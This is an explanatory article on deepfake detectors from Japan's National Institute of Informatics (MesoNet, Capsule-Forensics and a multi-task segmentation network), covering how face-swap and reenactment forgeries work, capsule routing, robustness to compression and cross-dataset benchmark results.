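# Junichi Yamagishi and Isao Echizen on detecting facial deepfakes: Capsule-Forensics and related work

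## What is a facial deepfake, and how did the NII group begin detecting them?

A facial deepfake is an image or video of someone's face that a forger has generated or altered with deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks that learn from examples. The word is also the name of a face-swapping program that appeared in autumn 2017 as a script for making pornographic videos and spread through online forums. In 2018, Junichi Yamagishi and Isao Echizen, professors at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), co-wrote one of the first detectors aimed at that program. They have since built several more, including Capsule-Forensics, many of them with Huy H. Nguyen.

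Yamagishi came to the subject from speech research. In a 2021 keynote talk, *Automatic detection of generated voices and faces*, Yamagishi listed twenty years of that research, including cloned voices for people with impaired speech. Echizen was a research engineer at Hitachi until 2007, according to *Isao Echizen*, an entry in the Japanese researcher directory researchmap. The Echizen Laboratory at NII works on multimedia security and privacy protection. Nguyen spent six months there as an intern in 2015, studying how to detect spoofed images. Nguyen's CV (2025) then lists a PhD under Yamagishi and Echizen at SOKENDAI, a Japanese graduate university, from 2016 to 2022.

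### How the 2017 face swap works

Nobody had described the 2017 program in an academic publication, so Afchar, Nozick and colleagues explained how it worked in *MesoNet* (2018) before proposing a way to detect its output. The program used autoencoders, which are pairs of networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. In the 2017 program, the input was a face of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers, which the encoder reduced to 1,024.

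To swap faces, the forger collects aligned pictures of two people, A and B, and trains one autoencoder on each. The two autoencoders share an encoder, $E$, but each has its own decoder, $D_A$ or $D_B$. Because $E$ has to encode both faces, it tends to capture what changes from picture to picture, such as lighting, position and expression. Each decoder stores the fixed shapes and details of its own person's face. After training, the forger passes a picture of A through the shared encoder and then through B's decoder. The output, $D_B(E(x_A))$, is B's face with A's expression and lighting. The program does this for every frame of the target video and merges each new face back into its frame.

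The result is often a little blurry because a list of 1,024 numbers cannot hold all the fine detail of a face. This blur is hard to avoid. A longer list would hold more detail, but it would also pass the shape of A's face to B's decoder, and the output would start to look like A again. Other errors occur when a hand or an object covers part of the face. The program may then skip the frame, smear a large area or draw the outline of the face twice. Afchar and colleagues expected better networks to remove these errors easily.

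### Reenactment and presentation attacks

Facial reenactment changes a person's expression but keeps their identity. The best-known method, Face2Face, dates from 2016 and uses conventional computer graphics rather than deep learning. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020), in *Face2Face*, describe a 3D face model with separate numbers for face shape, skin reflectance and expression. The program first reconstructs the target's face from existing footage. It then tracks the expressions of both the target and a source actor, who can sit in front of an ordinary webcam, and calculates the expression settings that would reproduce the actor's movement on the target's face. For the inside of the mouth, it finds the best match in the target's footage and warps that image to fit. Finally, it renders the altered face under the scene's estimated lighting and overlays it on the video, all in real time.

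Face2Face has no 1,024-number bottleneck, so there is little reason to expect the same blur in its output. A detector trained on the traces of one method may therefore miss fakes made by another.

A presentation attack is older and simpler than a deepfake. The attacker holds a printed photo or a replayed video in front of a camera to fool a face recognition system. Yamagishi distinguishes such attacks on systems from deepfakes, which deceive people on social networks or in online calls. The two categories can overlap, since an attacker could also use live reenactment to answer a login system that asks the user to move. According to a National Institute of Informatics (2025) release about a ministerial award, *Prof. ECHIZEN Isao and YAMAGISHI Junichi of NII and Prof. BABAGUCHI Noboru*, most researchers in the field worried about forged fingerprints, forged veins and printed faces before Echizen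 and colleagues turned to AI-generated media in 2016.

### Training and scoring a detector

The group's detectors are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The network slides the filter across the image, multiplies the pixels under it by the weights and adds up the products, which gives a map of where a certain pattern occurs. Further layers apply new filters to those maps, and a last stage turns the results into a score for "real" or "fake". The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds in labelled images, measures how far each score is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The researchers then test the network on images they left out of training.

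Yamagishi and Echizen had already tried this on an easier problem. In *Distinguishing Computer Graphics from Natural Images Using Convolution Neural Networks* (2018), written for a December 2017 workshop, they worked with Rahmouni, Nozick and colleagues to train a CNN to tell photographs from screenshots of five realistic video games. Some of the filters it learned resembled edge detectors that engineers had long designed by hand, while others were combinations that would have been hard to guess. The network classified 84.8% of small image patches correctly, against 75.0% for an older method with hand-designed filters. Pooling the evidence from all the patches of a full-size picture raised its accuracy to 93.2%.

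Nguyen joined the effort with a follow-up paper, *Modular Convolutional Neural Network for Discriminating between Computer-Generated Images and Photographic Images* (Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues, 2018). Its system took features from VGG-19, a network others had trained to recognise objects, and averaged the scores of randomly chosen patches. In one small experiment that anticipates MesoNet, features from the first three blocks of VGG-19 gave 97.7% accuracy on patches. Adding the two deepest blocks, which carry more of a picture's meaning, lowered accuracy to 96.1%.

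All these results are given as accuracy, the share of items that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy depends on the mix of real and fake items in the test set. If nine items in ten are real, a detector that labels everything "real" scores 90% without catching a single fake. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector calls an item fake. Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold in advance. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes that pass as real equals the share of real items flagged as fake, so lower is better. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

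### What compression destroys, and the FaceForensics datasets

Traditional image forensics often looks for faint statistical traces, such as disturbances in the noise that a camera sensor leaves in every picture. This works poorly on online video because sharing sites compress uploads, usually with the H.264 standard, and compression discards the fine detail that carries those traces.

*FaceForensics* (2018) measured the loss. Its dataset contains 1,004 YouTube videos, mostly of newscasters and similar subjects, altered with Face2Face to produce more than half a million frames. Each frame in the main set comes with a mask that marks the altered pixels. Of the videos, 704 are for training, 150 for validation (checking progress during training) and 150 for testing. The Niessner Lab's *FaceForensics* page distributes them in lossless form, so researchers can apply whatever compression they want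 to study.

The benchmark tests used uncompressed frames, light compression (an H.264 setting of 23) and strong compression (a setting of 40), with equal numbers of real and fake frames. A classifier with hand-designed noise features fell from 99.4% accuracy on uncompressed frames to 75.9% under light compression and 58.2% under strong compression, not far above guessing. XceptionNet, a large CNN, lost much less accuracy, scoring 99.9%, 98.1% and 87.8% at the same three levels.

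A year later, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) extended the collection in *FaceForensics++*. The new dataset has 1,000 real YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes, with more than 1.8 million manipulated images. Two of its four methods swap faces: the autoencoder program and an older graphics-based one called FaceSwap. The other two, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, alter expressions. The team also showed 204 people, mostly computer science students, a set of images that was half real and half fake. They were right 68.7% of the time on uncompressed images and 58.7% under strong compression, and they found the fakes with altered expressions particularly hard to spot. FaceForensics++ was released after MesoNet but became a standard test for later detectors.

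### MesoNet

Afchar and Nozick, who worked in France and at a French-Japanese laboratory, wrote *MesoNet* with Yamagishi and Echizen. They look for forgeries at a scale they call mesoscopic, between pixel noise and what a picture means. They argue that compression ruins analysis of pixel noise, and that even people struggle to tell a forged face from a real one at the level of meaning. They use a network with few layers because it never builds up very abstract features, which suits the scale in between.

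They began with more complex networks and kept simplifying them as long as the results did not get worse. The final network, Meso-4, has four layers of filters, each followed by a step that shrinks its output, and then a small classifier with one hidden layer. It has 27,977 trainable parameters, about a seventh of the number of values in a single 256 × 256 colour input image.

The second version, MesoInception-4, has 28,615 parameters. It replaces the first two filter layers with modules that run filters of several shapes side by side and stack the results. Some of these filters are "dilated", meaning their nine weights are spaced further apart to cover a wider area without adding weights. Neither design could detect both kinds of forgery well with one set of weights, so the authors trained each network separately for deepfakes and for Face2Face.

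The researchers used 300 videos from the existing FaceForensics dataset to train for Face2Face detection, but they knew of no deepfake dataset. Making their own deepfakes would have taken days of computing for every pair of faces, so they downloaded 175 forged videos from various online platforms. These ran from two seconds to three minutes and were compressed to different degrees. The researchers extracted the faces, added real ones from other internet sources, and removed bad crops by hand. The dataset was realistic because its fakes were in actual circulation. But the real faces came from different footage, so a network could in principle learn some irrelevant difference between the sources. They tried to limit that risk by matching the proportions of good and poor resolution in the two classes.

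Training took a few hours on a consumer computer, with small random changes of zoom, rotation, brightness and hue to keep the networks from memorising the pictures. Afchar and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2018:

| Test | Meso-4 | MesoInception-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, single frames | 89.1% | 91.7% |
| Deepfakes, whole videos | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Face2Face, single frames, lossless | 94.6% | 96.8% |
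| Face2Face, single frames, light compression | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Face2Face, single frames, strong compression | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Face2Face, whole videos, light compression | 95.3% | 95.3% |

On single frames, both networks wrongly flagged about one in ten real faces from the deepfake test set as fake. The authors attributed the accuracy limit of around 90% to the very low resolution of some faces.

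The whole-video figures come from averaging the network's scores over each video's frames. Afchar and colleagues point out that averaging has no theoretical guarantee of helping, because frames of one video closely resemble each other and the network may make the same mistake on all of them. In practice, most frames in most videos show a clear, steady face, and their scores outweigh those of the occasional frame with motion blur or a hand in the way. For MesoInception-4 on deepfakes, averaging cut the error from 8.3% to 1.6%. Afchar and colleagues also tried averaging only the frames that the codec stores whole, expecting these to suffer less from compression. Accuracy dropped to 93.2% for Meso-4 and 95.9% for MesoInception-4, perhaps because a short clip may contain as few as three such frames.

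The paper's headline rates, 98% for deepfakes and 95% for Face2Face, are whole-video results, and the second applies only to light compression. Strong compression lowered both networks' accuracy on single frames by more than ten points, and the simpler Meso-4 did slightly better under those conditions. It is also unclear how MesoNet compared with XceptionNet, the best large network of its day. *FaceForensics* had reported 98.1% for XceptionNet on lightly compressed frames, well above MesoNet. When Afchar and colleagues trained XceptionNet themselves, they got only 93.5%, practically level with MesoInception-4, and they did not explain the discrepancy.

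They examined what the networks had learned by generating, for some units in Meso-4's hidden layer, the image that would activate each unit most. Units that pushed the score towards "real" produced images with sharp eyes, noses and mouths, while those that pushed it towards "forged" produced a smooth face against a detailed background. The detector therefore seems to have learned largely to detect the blur caused by the autoencoder's bottleneck. That is a sensible cue, but a forger with a sharper generator would remove it.

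*MesoNet* stated that, to its authors' knowledge, no other method was dedicated to detecting deepfakes. Yamagishi later called MesoNet the world's first deepfake detector, and the National Institute of Informatics credited the group with the first use of AI to detect fake facial images. The institute's claim is the broadest and is hard to support, so the paper's narrower statement is safer. *FaceForensics* had already tested a neural network that Zhou and colleagues designed in 2017 to detect face swaps from two other programs, and a detector that looked for unnatural blinking appeared at the same 2018 workshop as MesoNet.

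The group released the code for MesoNet, and by 2021 at least 30 published papers had used it as a baseline, the existing method against which researchers measure a new one. Echizen (2024) gave the paper's citation count as 1,551.

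## How does Capsule-Forensics work, and does it survive compression, blur and noise?

MesoNet needed one set of weights for deepfakes and another for Face2Face. In *Capsule-Forensics*, Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen (2018) wanted one design that could detect replayed photos and videos, swapped faces, reenacted faces and wholly computer-generated images. The NII group posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it the following year at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. They still trained a separate network for each dataset and left mixed attacks to future work.

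### From a face to three capsules

If the input is a video, the program splits it into frames. It finds the face in each frame, crops it and scales the crop to 128 × 128 pixels. The crop then passes through the layers of VGG-19 up to and including the third max-pooling layer. VGG-19 is an object-recognition network that the group had already used in its modular detector. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block of a map, and each max-pooling layer in VGG-19 halves the height and width, so a 128 × 128 crop ends up as maps of 16 × 16. Using deeper layers would have brought in biases from object recognition, as Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen (2019) explain in *Use of a Capsule Network to Detect Fake Images and Videos*, an extended version of the first paper.

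These maps go to three "primary" capsules. A capsule is a small group of network units whose output is a vector and not a single number. All three have the same layout, but they start from different random weights and so end up with different filters. Each capsule applies some more filters to the maps and then a step called statistical pooling, which reduces each filter's map to its mean and variance:

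$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} I_{kij}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{1}{HW-1}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}(I_{kij}-\mu_k)^2$$

Here $I_{kij}$ is the value at row $i$ and column $j$ of the map from filter $k$, and $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. A final set of filters turns these statistics into the capsule's output vector.

Pooling discards where on the face a pattern occurred, but its statistics still capture the differences in texture and colour that often exist between a swapped face and its surroundings. In a 2022 handbook chapter, *Capsule-Forensics Networks for Deepfake Detection*, Nguyen et al. tested a later version of the network without this step. Accuracy fell from 92.00% to 87.70%, and the part of the network outside VGG-19 grew to more than four times its size.

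### Dynamic routing

Capsule networks come from object recognition. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used the length of a capsule's vector to represent the probability that an object is present, and its direction to represent properties such as position, size and slant. Each part's capsule predicts the vector of the whole object, and if the predictions agree, the object is probably there. On handwritten digits, their network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a conventional CNN with about four times as many parameters.

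Capsule-Forensics uses the same mechanism for a different purpose. It has no parts and wholes to assemble, only three readings of one face, and two output capsules, "real" and "fake". Each primary capsule $i$ multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to get a prediction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$ for each output capsule $j$. Routing then decides how much each prediction counts:

1. Set a running agreement total $b_{ij}$ to zero for every pair of primary and output capsules.
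2. Turn the totals into weights, $c_{ij} = e^{b_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{b_{ik}}$, so that each primary capsule's weights add up to 1. This operation is called softmax.
3. Add up the weighted predictions for each output capsule, $\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$, and "squash" the sum to get the output $\mathbf{v}_j$.
4. Update the totals, $b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} \cdot \mathbf{v}_j$, and return to step 2.

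The dot product in step 4 is positive when a prediction points the same way as the output and negative when it points the opposite way. The squash function keeps a vector's direction but changes its length:

$$\text{squash}(\mathbf{s}) = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}{1+\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}\,\frac{\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert}$$

Squashing shrinks short vectors almost to nothing and gives long ones a length just under 1. Nguyen's team also squashed the primary capsules' vectors before routing, which made training more stable. They ran two rounds of routing.

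Sabour's network reads its answer from the length of the output vectors. Capsule-Forensics instead compares the two output vectors element by element, applies softmax to each pair and averages the results over all $m$ elements:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{fake}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\frac{e^{v_{\text{fake},d}}}{e^{v_{\text{fake},d}}+e^{v_{\text{real},d}}}$$

For a video, the program averages this score over the frames.

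An illustrative example, with invented two-element vectors, shows the arithmetic:

| Primary capsule | Prediction for "fake" | Prediction for "real" | Weight towards "fake", round 1 | Weight towards "fake", round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |

In round 1, all weights are equal. The weighted sum for "fake" is (1.5, 0), which squashes to (0.69, 0), and the sum for "real" is (0, 0.5), which squashes to (0, 0.20). Capsule 3's prediction for "fake" points away from the output, so its agreement is −0.69, while its agreement with "real" is 0.20. Softmax turns these values into weights of 0.29 for "fake" and 0.71 for "real". Capsules 1 and 2 agree with the "fake" output, so their weights for "fake" increase. Round 2 therefore gives (0.89, 0) for "fake" and (0, 0.37) for "real".

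On the first element, 0.89 against 0 gives "fake" a share of 0.71. On the second, 0 against 0.37 gives it 0.41. The average is 0.56, so the detector labels the face fake. Both output vectors are shorter than 1, so with two elements the formula can't give more than about 0.80, which makes 0.56 less marginal than it looks. Round 1 alone would have given the same score, because the second round lengthened both output vectors.

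### How much does routing contribute?

Nguyen et al. checked this by replacing routing with the usual way of merging features in a CNN. With three capsules and small crops, routing was ahead by 88.57% to 86.26%. With ten capsules and larger crops, the lead shrank to 92.00% against 91.82%, much less than the effect of statistical pooling. (The chapter also prints a different routing rule, in which the primary capsules compete for influence over each element of an output. The example above follows the 2018 and 2019 papers.)

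Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) examined capsule networks one component at a time in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* and found that dynamic routing can reduce robustness. They tested distorted shapes and overlapping digits, though, not compressed faces.

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) measured a network with four routing layers and found that routing in the middle layers was almost static, meaning that each active capsule's destination was largely fixed in advance. Capsule-Forensics has only one routing step, and its routing weights vary with the type of forgery. In the handbook chapter, they look similar for the two graphics-based methods, Face2Face and FaceSwap, but different for deepfakes.

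### Results in 2018 and 2019

For replayed photos and videos, Nguyen and colleagues used the REPLAY-ATTACK dataset and reported the half total error rate (HTER), which averages the share of fakes that pass as real and the share of real items flagged as fake. The other rows of this table give accuracy.

| Test | Capsule-Forensics | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| REPLAY-ATTACK (HTER) | 0.00% | 0.00% |
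| MesoNet deepfakes, frames | 95.93% | 92.36% |
| MesoNet deepfakes, videos | 99.23% | 98.40% |
| FaceForensics, lossless | 99.37% | 99.93% |
| FaceForensics, light compression | 96.50% | 98.13% |
| FaceForensics, strong compression | 81.00% | 87.81% |
| Game screenshots and photographs, full size | 100.00% | 99.86% |

These figures are for a version trained with small random changes to the routing matrices, which make the network less likely to memorise its training images. Without these changes, it scored 97.69% on the deepfake videos, below MesoInception-4. Its perfect score on REPLAY-ATTACK matched that of the group's own modular detector.

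The paper describes its FaceForensics results as comparable to the best, which is fair only for lossless and lightly compressed frames. Under strong compression, Capsule-Forensics trailed XceptionNet by almost seven points. It also trailed Meso-4, which scored 83.2% with about a hundredth as many parameters.

The 2019 extension enlarged the crops to 300 × 300 pixels, raised the number of primary capsules to ten and added dropout, which sets a random 5% of the prediction values to zero during training. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on FaceForensics++ with three forgery methods and all three compression levels mixed together. Larger crops helped most. With three capsules, they raised accuracy from 87.73% to 90.02% and cut the EER from 15.69% to 10.95%.

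The final version of Capsule-Forensics performed about as well as XceptionNet, and its clear advantage was its size, with 3.9 million parameters against 20.8 million. Its accuracy was 92.02%, against 91.46% for XceptionNet, but XceptionNet had a slightly lower equal error rate (EER), 9.98% against 10.26%. Three quarters of the test images were fake, so a detector that labelled every image "fake" would have been 75% accurate.

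### The jury comparison

Nguyen and colleagues compare the primary capsules to jurors who jointly decide the detection result. To see what each capsule had learned, they used guided back-propagation, which traces a network's response back to the pixels that influenced it. The maps highlighted mainly the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face, and they differed between capsules. In one example, the third capsule missed the forgery, but the other two detected it and the final result was correct.

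The comparison with a jury is imperfect because jurors talk and change their minds, whereas a primary capsule's output stays fixed during routing and only its weight changes. If two capsules made the same mistake, routing would favour them over the one that was right. The researchers argue that a CNN with only the third capsule would have missed the forgery, but a network trained with one capsule might well have learned different filters.

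The maps also do not show where a face was altered, because real faces produced highlights in much the same places as fake ones. They therefore indicate which regions the network examines, but not what it detects there.

### Tests on processed images

In the handbook chapter, Nguyen et al. reported that Capsule-Forensics had an accuracy of 97.27% on uncompressed frames, 94.62% under moderate compression and 84.11% under strong compression. Under strong compression, XceptionNet had a slightly lower accuracy of 83.25%, but its HTER was better, at 17.33% compared with 21.64% for Capsule-Forensics. The training data for these networks included compressed frames.

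A group at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, tried a harder case. Lu, Upenik and Ebrahimi (2021), in *Impact of Benign Modifications on Discriminative Performance of Deepfake Detectors*, took a Capsule-Forensics model trained only on unprocessed frames and tested it on frames that they had compressed, blurred, brightened or otherwise changed. They give AUC as a percentage, so 50% is chance:

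| Operation | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.25% | 71.35% |
| H.264, light compression | 76.38% | 67.96% |
| H.264, strong compression | 68.23% | 60.04% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.14% | 69.17% |
| Gaussian blur, 5-pixel filter | 72.60% | 62.60% |
| Gamma correction, 0.4 | 78.33% | 58.74% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 56.61% | 55.47% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.05 | 27.66% | 49.58% |
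| Enlargement by 1.3 | 83.18% | 75.30% |

The accuracy column is misleading because the test set had 140 real videos and 560 fakes. Always answering "fake" would score 80%, almost the same as the model's 80.25% on untouched frames. Gamma correction, a non-linear change of brightness, barely changed accuracy but cut AUC by more than twelve points. Under heavy noise, AUC was at chance and accuracy fell to 27.66%, which means the model labeled most of the fakes as real.

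Lu and colleagues attribute the low starting point to differences in face detection and training, among other things, and argue that it doesn't affect their conclusions about the relative effect of each operation. It is unclear exactly which model they tested, since they describe it as the one NII released but say it was trained on four forgery methods, while the 2019 paper used three. The direction of the changes is still informative, but the absolute figures are a poor guide to what a well-trained Capsule-Forensics can do.

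A later EPFL study, Lu and Ebrahimi's *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023), fixes much of this. They trained Capsule-Forensics and XceptionNet themselves, and both scored above 99% AUC on unaltered FaceForensics++ frames. They then applied each operation at several strengths. The first two columns of figures below are for networks trained only on uncompressed frames. The last column is for Capsule-Forensics trained on deliberately degraded frames.

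| AUC, averaged over strengths | Capsule-Forensics | XceptionNet | Capsule-Forensics, degraded training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| JPEG | 78.0% | 62.3% | 96.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.6% | 50.5% | 91.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 59.2% | 58.4% | 89.2% |
| Gamma correction | 86.2% | 80.8% | 88.2% |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging | 57.9% | 58.3% | 76.9% |
| All operations | 65.4% | 60.1% | 86.2% |

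A detector that was nearly perfect on clean images could thus still do badly on altered ones. Capsule-Forensics handled JPEG compression, noise and gamma changes better than XceptionNet. Under mild JPEG compression (quality 95), for example, it scored 97.9% against XceptionNet's 76.8%. But this lead depended on the training data. When Lu and Ebrahimi trained both networks on lightly compressed frames, XceptionNet scored higher overall, 75.0% to 73.4%, although Capsule-Forensics still did better on noisy frames.

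### Training on degraded images

The method used for the last column imitates what happens to a picture between the camera and the viewer. For each training image, the program may change the brightness or contrast (50% chance), blur the image (50%), add noise (30%) and compress it as a JPEG (70%). It picks the strength of each step at random.

When Lu and Ebrahimi applied the chain without randomness, Capsule-Forensics still averaged 84.1% across the operations, but its AUC on unaltered frames dropped to 93.1%. Training on a mixture of the three FaceForensics++ compression levels helped less, with an average of 75.0%.

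Some of the gain is unsurprising, because noise, blur and JPEG compression occur in both the training chain and the tests. But performance on shrunken images also improved by 19 points, even though the chain does not include shrinking. Performance stayed at 58.1% on images shrunk by a factor of 16, however, and training did not improve performance on upside-down videos.

XceptionNet gained even more from this training. Its average AUC on processed videos rose from 61.8% to 87.2%, while Capsule-Forensics rose from 66.6% to 82.9%. The advantage Capsule-Forensics had after training on clean frames is therefore weak evidence that capsules are inherently more robust. *CapsFake* (2025) reports F1 scores (a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms) above 94% under noise, blur and JPEG compression for a later capsule-based detector, but that detector is a different network built for a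 different task, detecting photographs edited by text instruction.

Compression still weakens newer detectors. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) found that strong compression lowered the performance of the detectors it tested by an average of 4.4% on frames and 7.5% on videos. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested 15 detectors on wholly synthetic videos of people. On videos matched to FaceForensics++, strong H.264 compression cut their average AUC from 68.4% to 45.4%, slightly worse than guessing. On a set matched to laboratory recordings, the average fell only from 68.9% to 61.1%. Strong compression also reversed the ranking of the detectors, because the best ones relied on fine traces that compression destroys.

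## Can a detector show where a face was altered, and recognise a forgery method it has never seen?

Capsule-Forensics labels a face as real or fake but does not mark the altered area. *Multi-task Learning For Detecting and Segmenting Manipulated Facial Images and Videos* (Nguyen, Fang and colleagues, 2019) presents a network that labels the face and also marks the altered pixels, which is called segmentation. The shape of the marked area can be a clue to the forgery method. Face2Face alters a smooth region covering almost all the skin, the 2017 deepfake program alters a rectangle, and FaceSwap alters a polygon.

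Earlier detectors could locate a forged face only by sliding a small window across the whole picture and classifying every position, which takes a lot of computation. The new network processes one 256 × 256 crop of the face in a single pass.

### How the multi-task network works

An encoder compresses the crop into 128 features and splits them into two halves. Training pushes one half to become active for real faces and the other for fakes, so the network classifies a face by checking which half is more active. The activity of a half, $a_0$ for "real" or $a_1$ for "fake", is proportional to the average absolute value of its features. With $y_i = 1$ for a fake and $y_i = 0$ for a real face, the activation loss over $N$ training images is:

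$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(|a_{i,1}-y_i| + |a_{i,0}-(1-y_i)|\Big)$$

For a fake, the ideal is $a_1 = 1$ and $a_0 = 0$. If the network produces 0.8 and 0.1, that image adds 0.3 to the sum.

The features then go to a decoder. During training, a selection step sets the half that does not match the true label to zero, so the decoder has to work from the other half alone. The decoder begins as one network and then forks, like a Y. One branch draws a mask $s_i$ of the altered area, and the other rebuilds the input face as $\hat{x}_i$. The rebuilt face is only needed in training. Each branch has its own loss:

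$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big\lVert m_i\log s_i + (1-m_i)\log(1-s_i)\big\rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert_2$$

Here $m_i$ is the true mask and $x_i$ is the original image. The first loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and the second measures the distance between the two images.

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$. Nguyen and colleagues gave each term a weight of 1 because they considered classification and segmentation equally important and expected reconstruction to help with the mask. The split features came from ForensicTransfer, a 2018 detector by Cozzolino and colleagues, which gave reconstruction a weight of only 0.1.

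### Four tests after training on one method

The team trained the network on Face2Face only, using 704 real and 704 reenacted videos with light compression. They then ran four tests, two of which also used Face2Face. One of these used another person's expressions, as in training, and the other used the person's own expressions, which gives cleaner fakes. The remaining two tests used forgery methods absent from the training data.

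| Test forgeries | Classification accuracy | EER | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face2Face, another person's expressions | 92.77% | 8.18% | 90.27% |
| Face2Face, own expressions | 92.50% | 8.07% | 90.20% |
| Deepfakes, unseen | 52.32% | 42.24% | 70.37% |
| FaceSwap, unseen | 54.07% | 34.04% | 84.67% |
| FaceSwap, after fine-tuning | 83.71% | 15.07% | 93.01% |

Every test had as many real videos as fake ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The network did barely better than that on both unseen methods. Part of the problem on FaceSwap was a misplaced threshold. The EER of 34.04% means a better threshold would have given about 66% accuracy, but finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the new method.

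The masks seem to have held up much better, with 84.67% pixel accuracy on FaceSwap, and the team suggested using them as an extra clue when classification fails. But this figure is weak evidence that the network could locate an unfamiliar forgery, because pixel accuracy can be high for a poor mask when most pixels share a label. Suppose a forgery covers 40% of each fake crop, and half the crops are real. A network that never marks anything would be right on 60% of the pixels in fakes and 100% in real faces, or 80% overall. The overlap between the predicted and true altered areas would have revealed such a failure, but the team did not report it.

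Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on new data. For FaceSwap, the team fine-tuned the network on ten frames from each of 100 real and 100 fake videos, then tested it on other videos. Accuracy rose by almost 30 points. This is practical because an investigator could often collect 100 examples of a new method, but by then the method is no longer unseen. The team didn't report whether the fine-tuned network could still detect Face2Face.

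### Do the tasks help each other?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that sharing information between the tasks improves the whole network, but their comparisons support this only in part. On familiar forgeries, a version without the segmentation branch classified slightly more accurately than the full network (93.63% against 92.77%). That version used the older loss weights, so the fairest comparison is with a network that kept those loss weights and added the segmentation branch, which scored 92.60%.

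With those older weights, adding the reconstruction branch raised accuracy on unseen methods from 51.21% to 53.75% for deepfakes and from 53.39% to 56.82% for FaceSwap. After fine-tuning, however, the version with the branch was less accurate than the version without it (78.57% versus 82.00%). The full network with equal weights did best after fine-tuning, so the choice of weights may matter as much as the extra task. Reconstruction improved the masks slightly, raising pixel accuracy on familiar forgeries from 89.21% to 90.27%.

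A shallower network based on ForensicTransfer had the best result on unseen deepfakes, 64.75%. Its input was images filtered to leave mostly fine detail. It was more than ten points worse than the full network on familiar forgeries. The team thought the deeper networks had probably overfitted, learning details specific to the training data.

### The same detectors on other datasets

In *Celeb-DF*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested detectors on better-made face swaps, using a dataset of 590 real videos of 59 celebrities and 5,639 fakes. They generated larger faces than the early deepfake programs did, matched the colours, improved the blending masks and reduced flicker, which removed many of the flaws that detectors relied on. They ran each detector with the weights its developers had published, so the detectors had been trained on different data. The multi-task network had been trained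 on FaceForensics, which contains only Face2Face forgeries. The results are therefore a poor way to rank the designs.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *DeepfakeBench* by training 15 detectors on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos, using the same face cropping and much the same training procedure. Capsule-Forensics had an average AUC of 82.2% within FaceForensics++ and 74.9% across eight other datasets. XceptionNet's average fell from 94.5% to 77.2%, so its lead over Capsule-Forensics shrank from about twelve points to about two.

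*Celeb-DF++* extended the celebrity dataset to 22 forgery methods, including recent face swaps, reenactment, and "talking faces" animated from an audio recording. The next table gives AUC on single frames. The first two columns of figures come from the 2019 test with published weights, and the last two from detectors trained on FaceForensics++ in the later benchmarks.

| Detector | FaceForensics++ deepfakes, 2019 | Celeb-DF, 2019 | Celeb-DF, 2023 | Celeb-DF++, 2025 |
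|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meso-4 | 84.7% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 48.3% |
| MesoInception-4 | 83.0% | 53.6% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| Multi-task network | 76.3% | 54.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Capsule-Forensics | 96.6% | 57.5% | 74.7% | 70.9% |
| XceptionNet | 99.7% | 65.3% | 73.7% | 73.7% |

In 2019, all the NII detectors performed close to chance on Celeb-DF. Four years later, Capsule-Forensics scored 17 points higher on the same dataset with essentially the same design. The new training and image preparation probably explain much of the gain, though differences in the test videos may explain some of it. Yan and colleagues likewise found that plain CNNs came close to more elaborate detectors when they trained both the same way, and that pre-training on ordinary photographs could add about ten points.

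Averages across datasets also depend heavily on which datasets a benchmark includes. In *DeepfakeBench*, Meso-4 averaged higher on the other datasets (65.5%) than within FaceForensics++ (61.0%), largely because it scored an AUC of 91.1% on one easy dataset.

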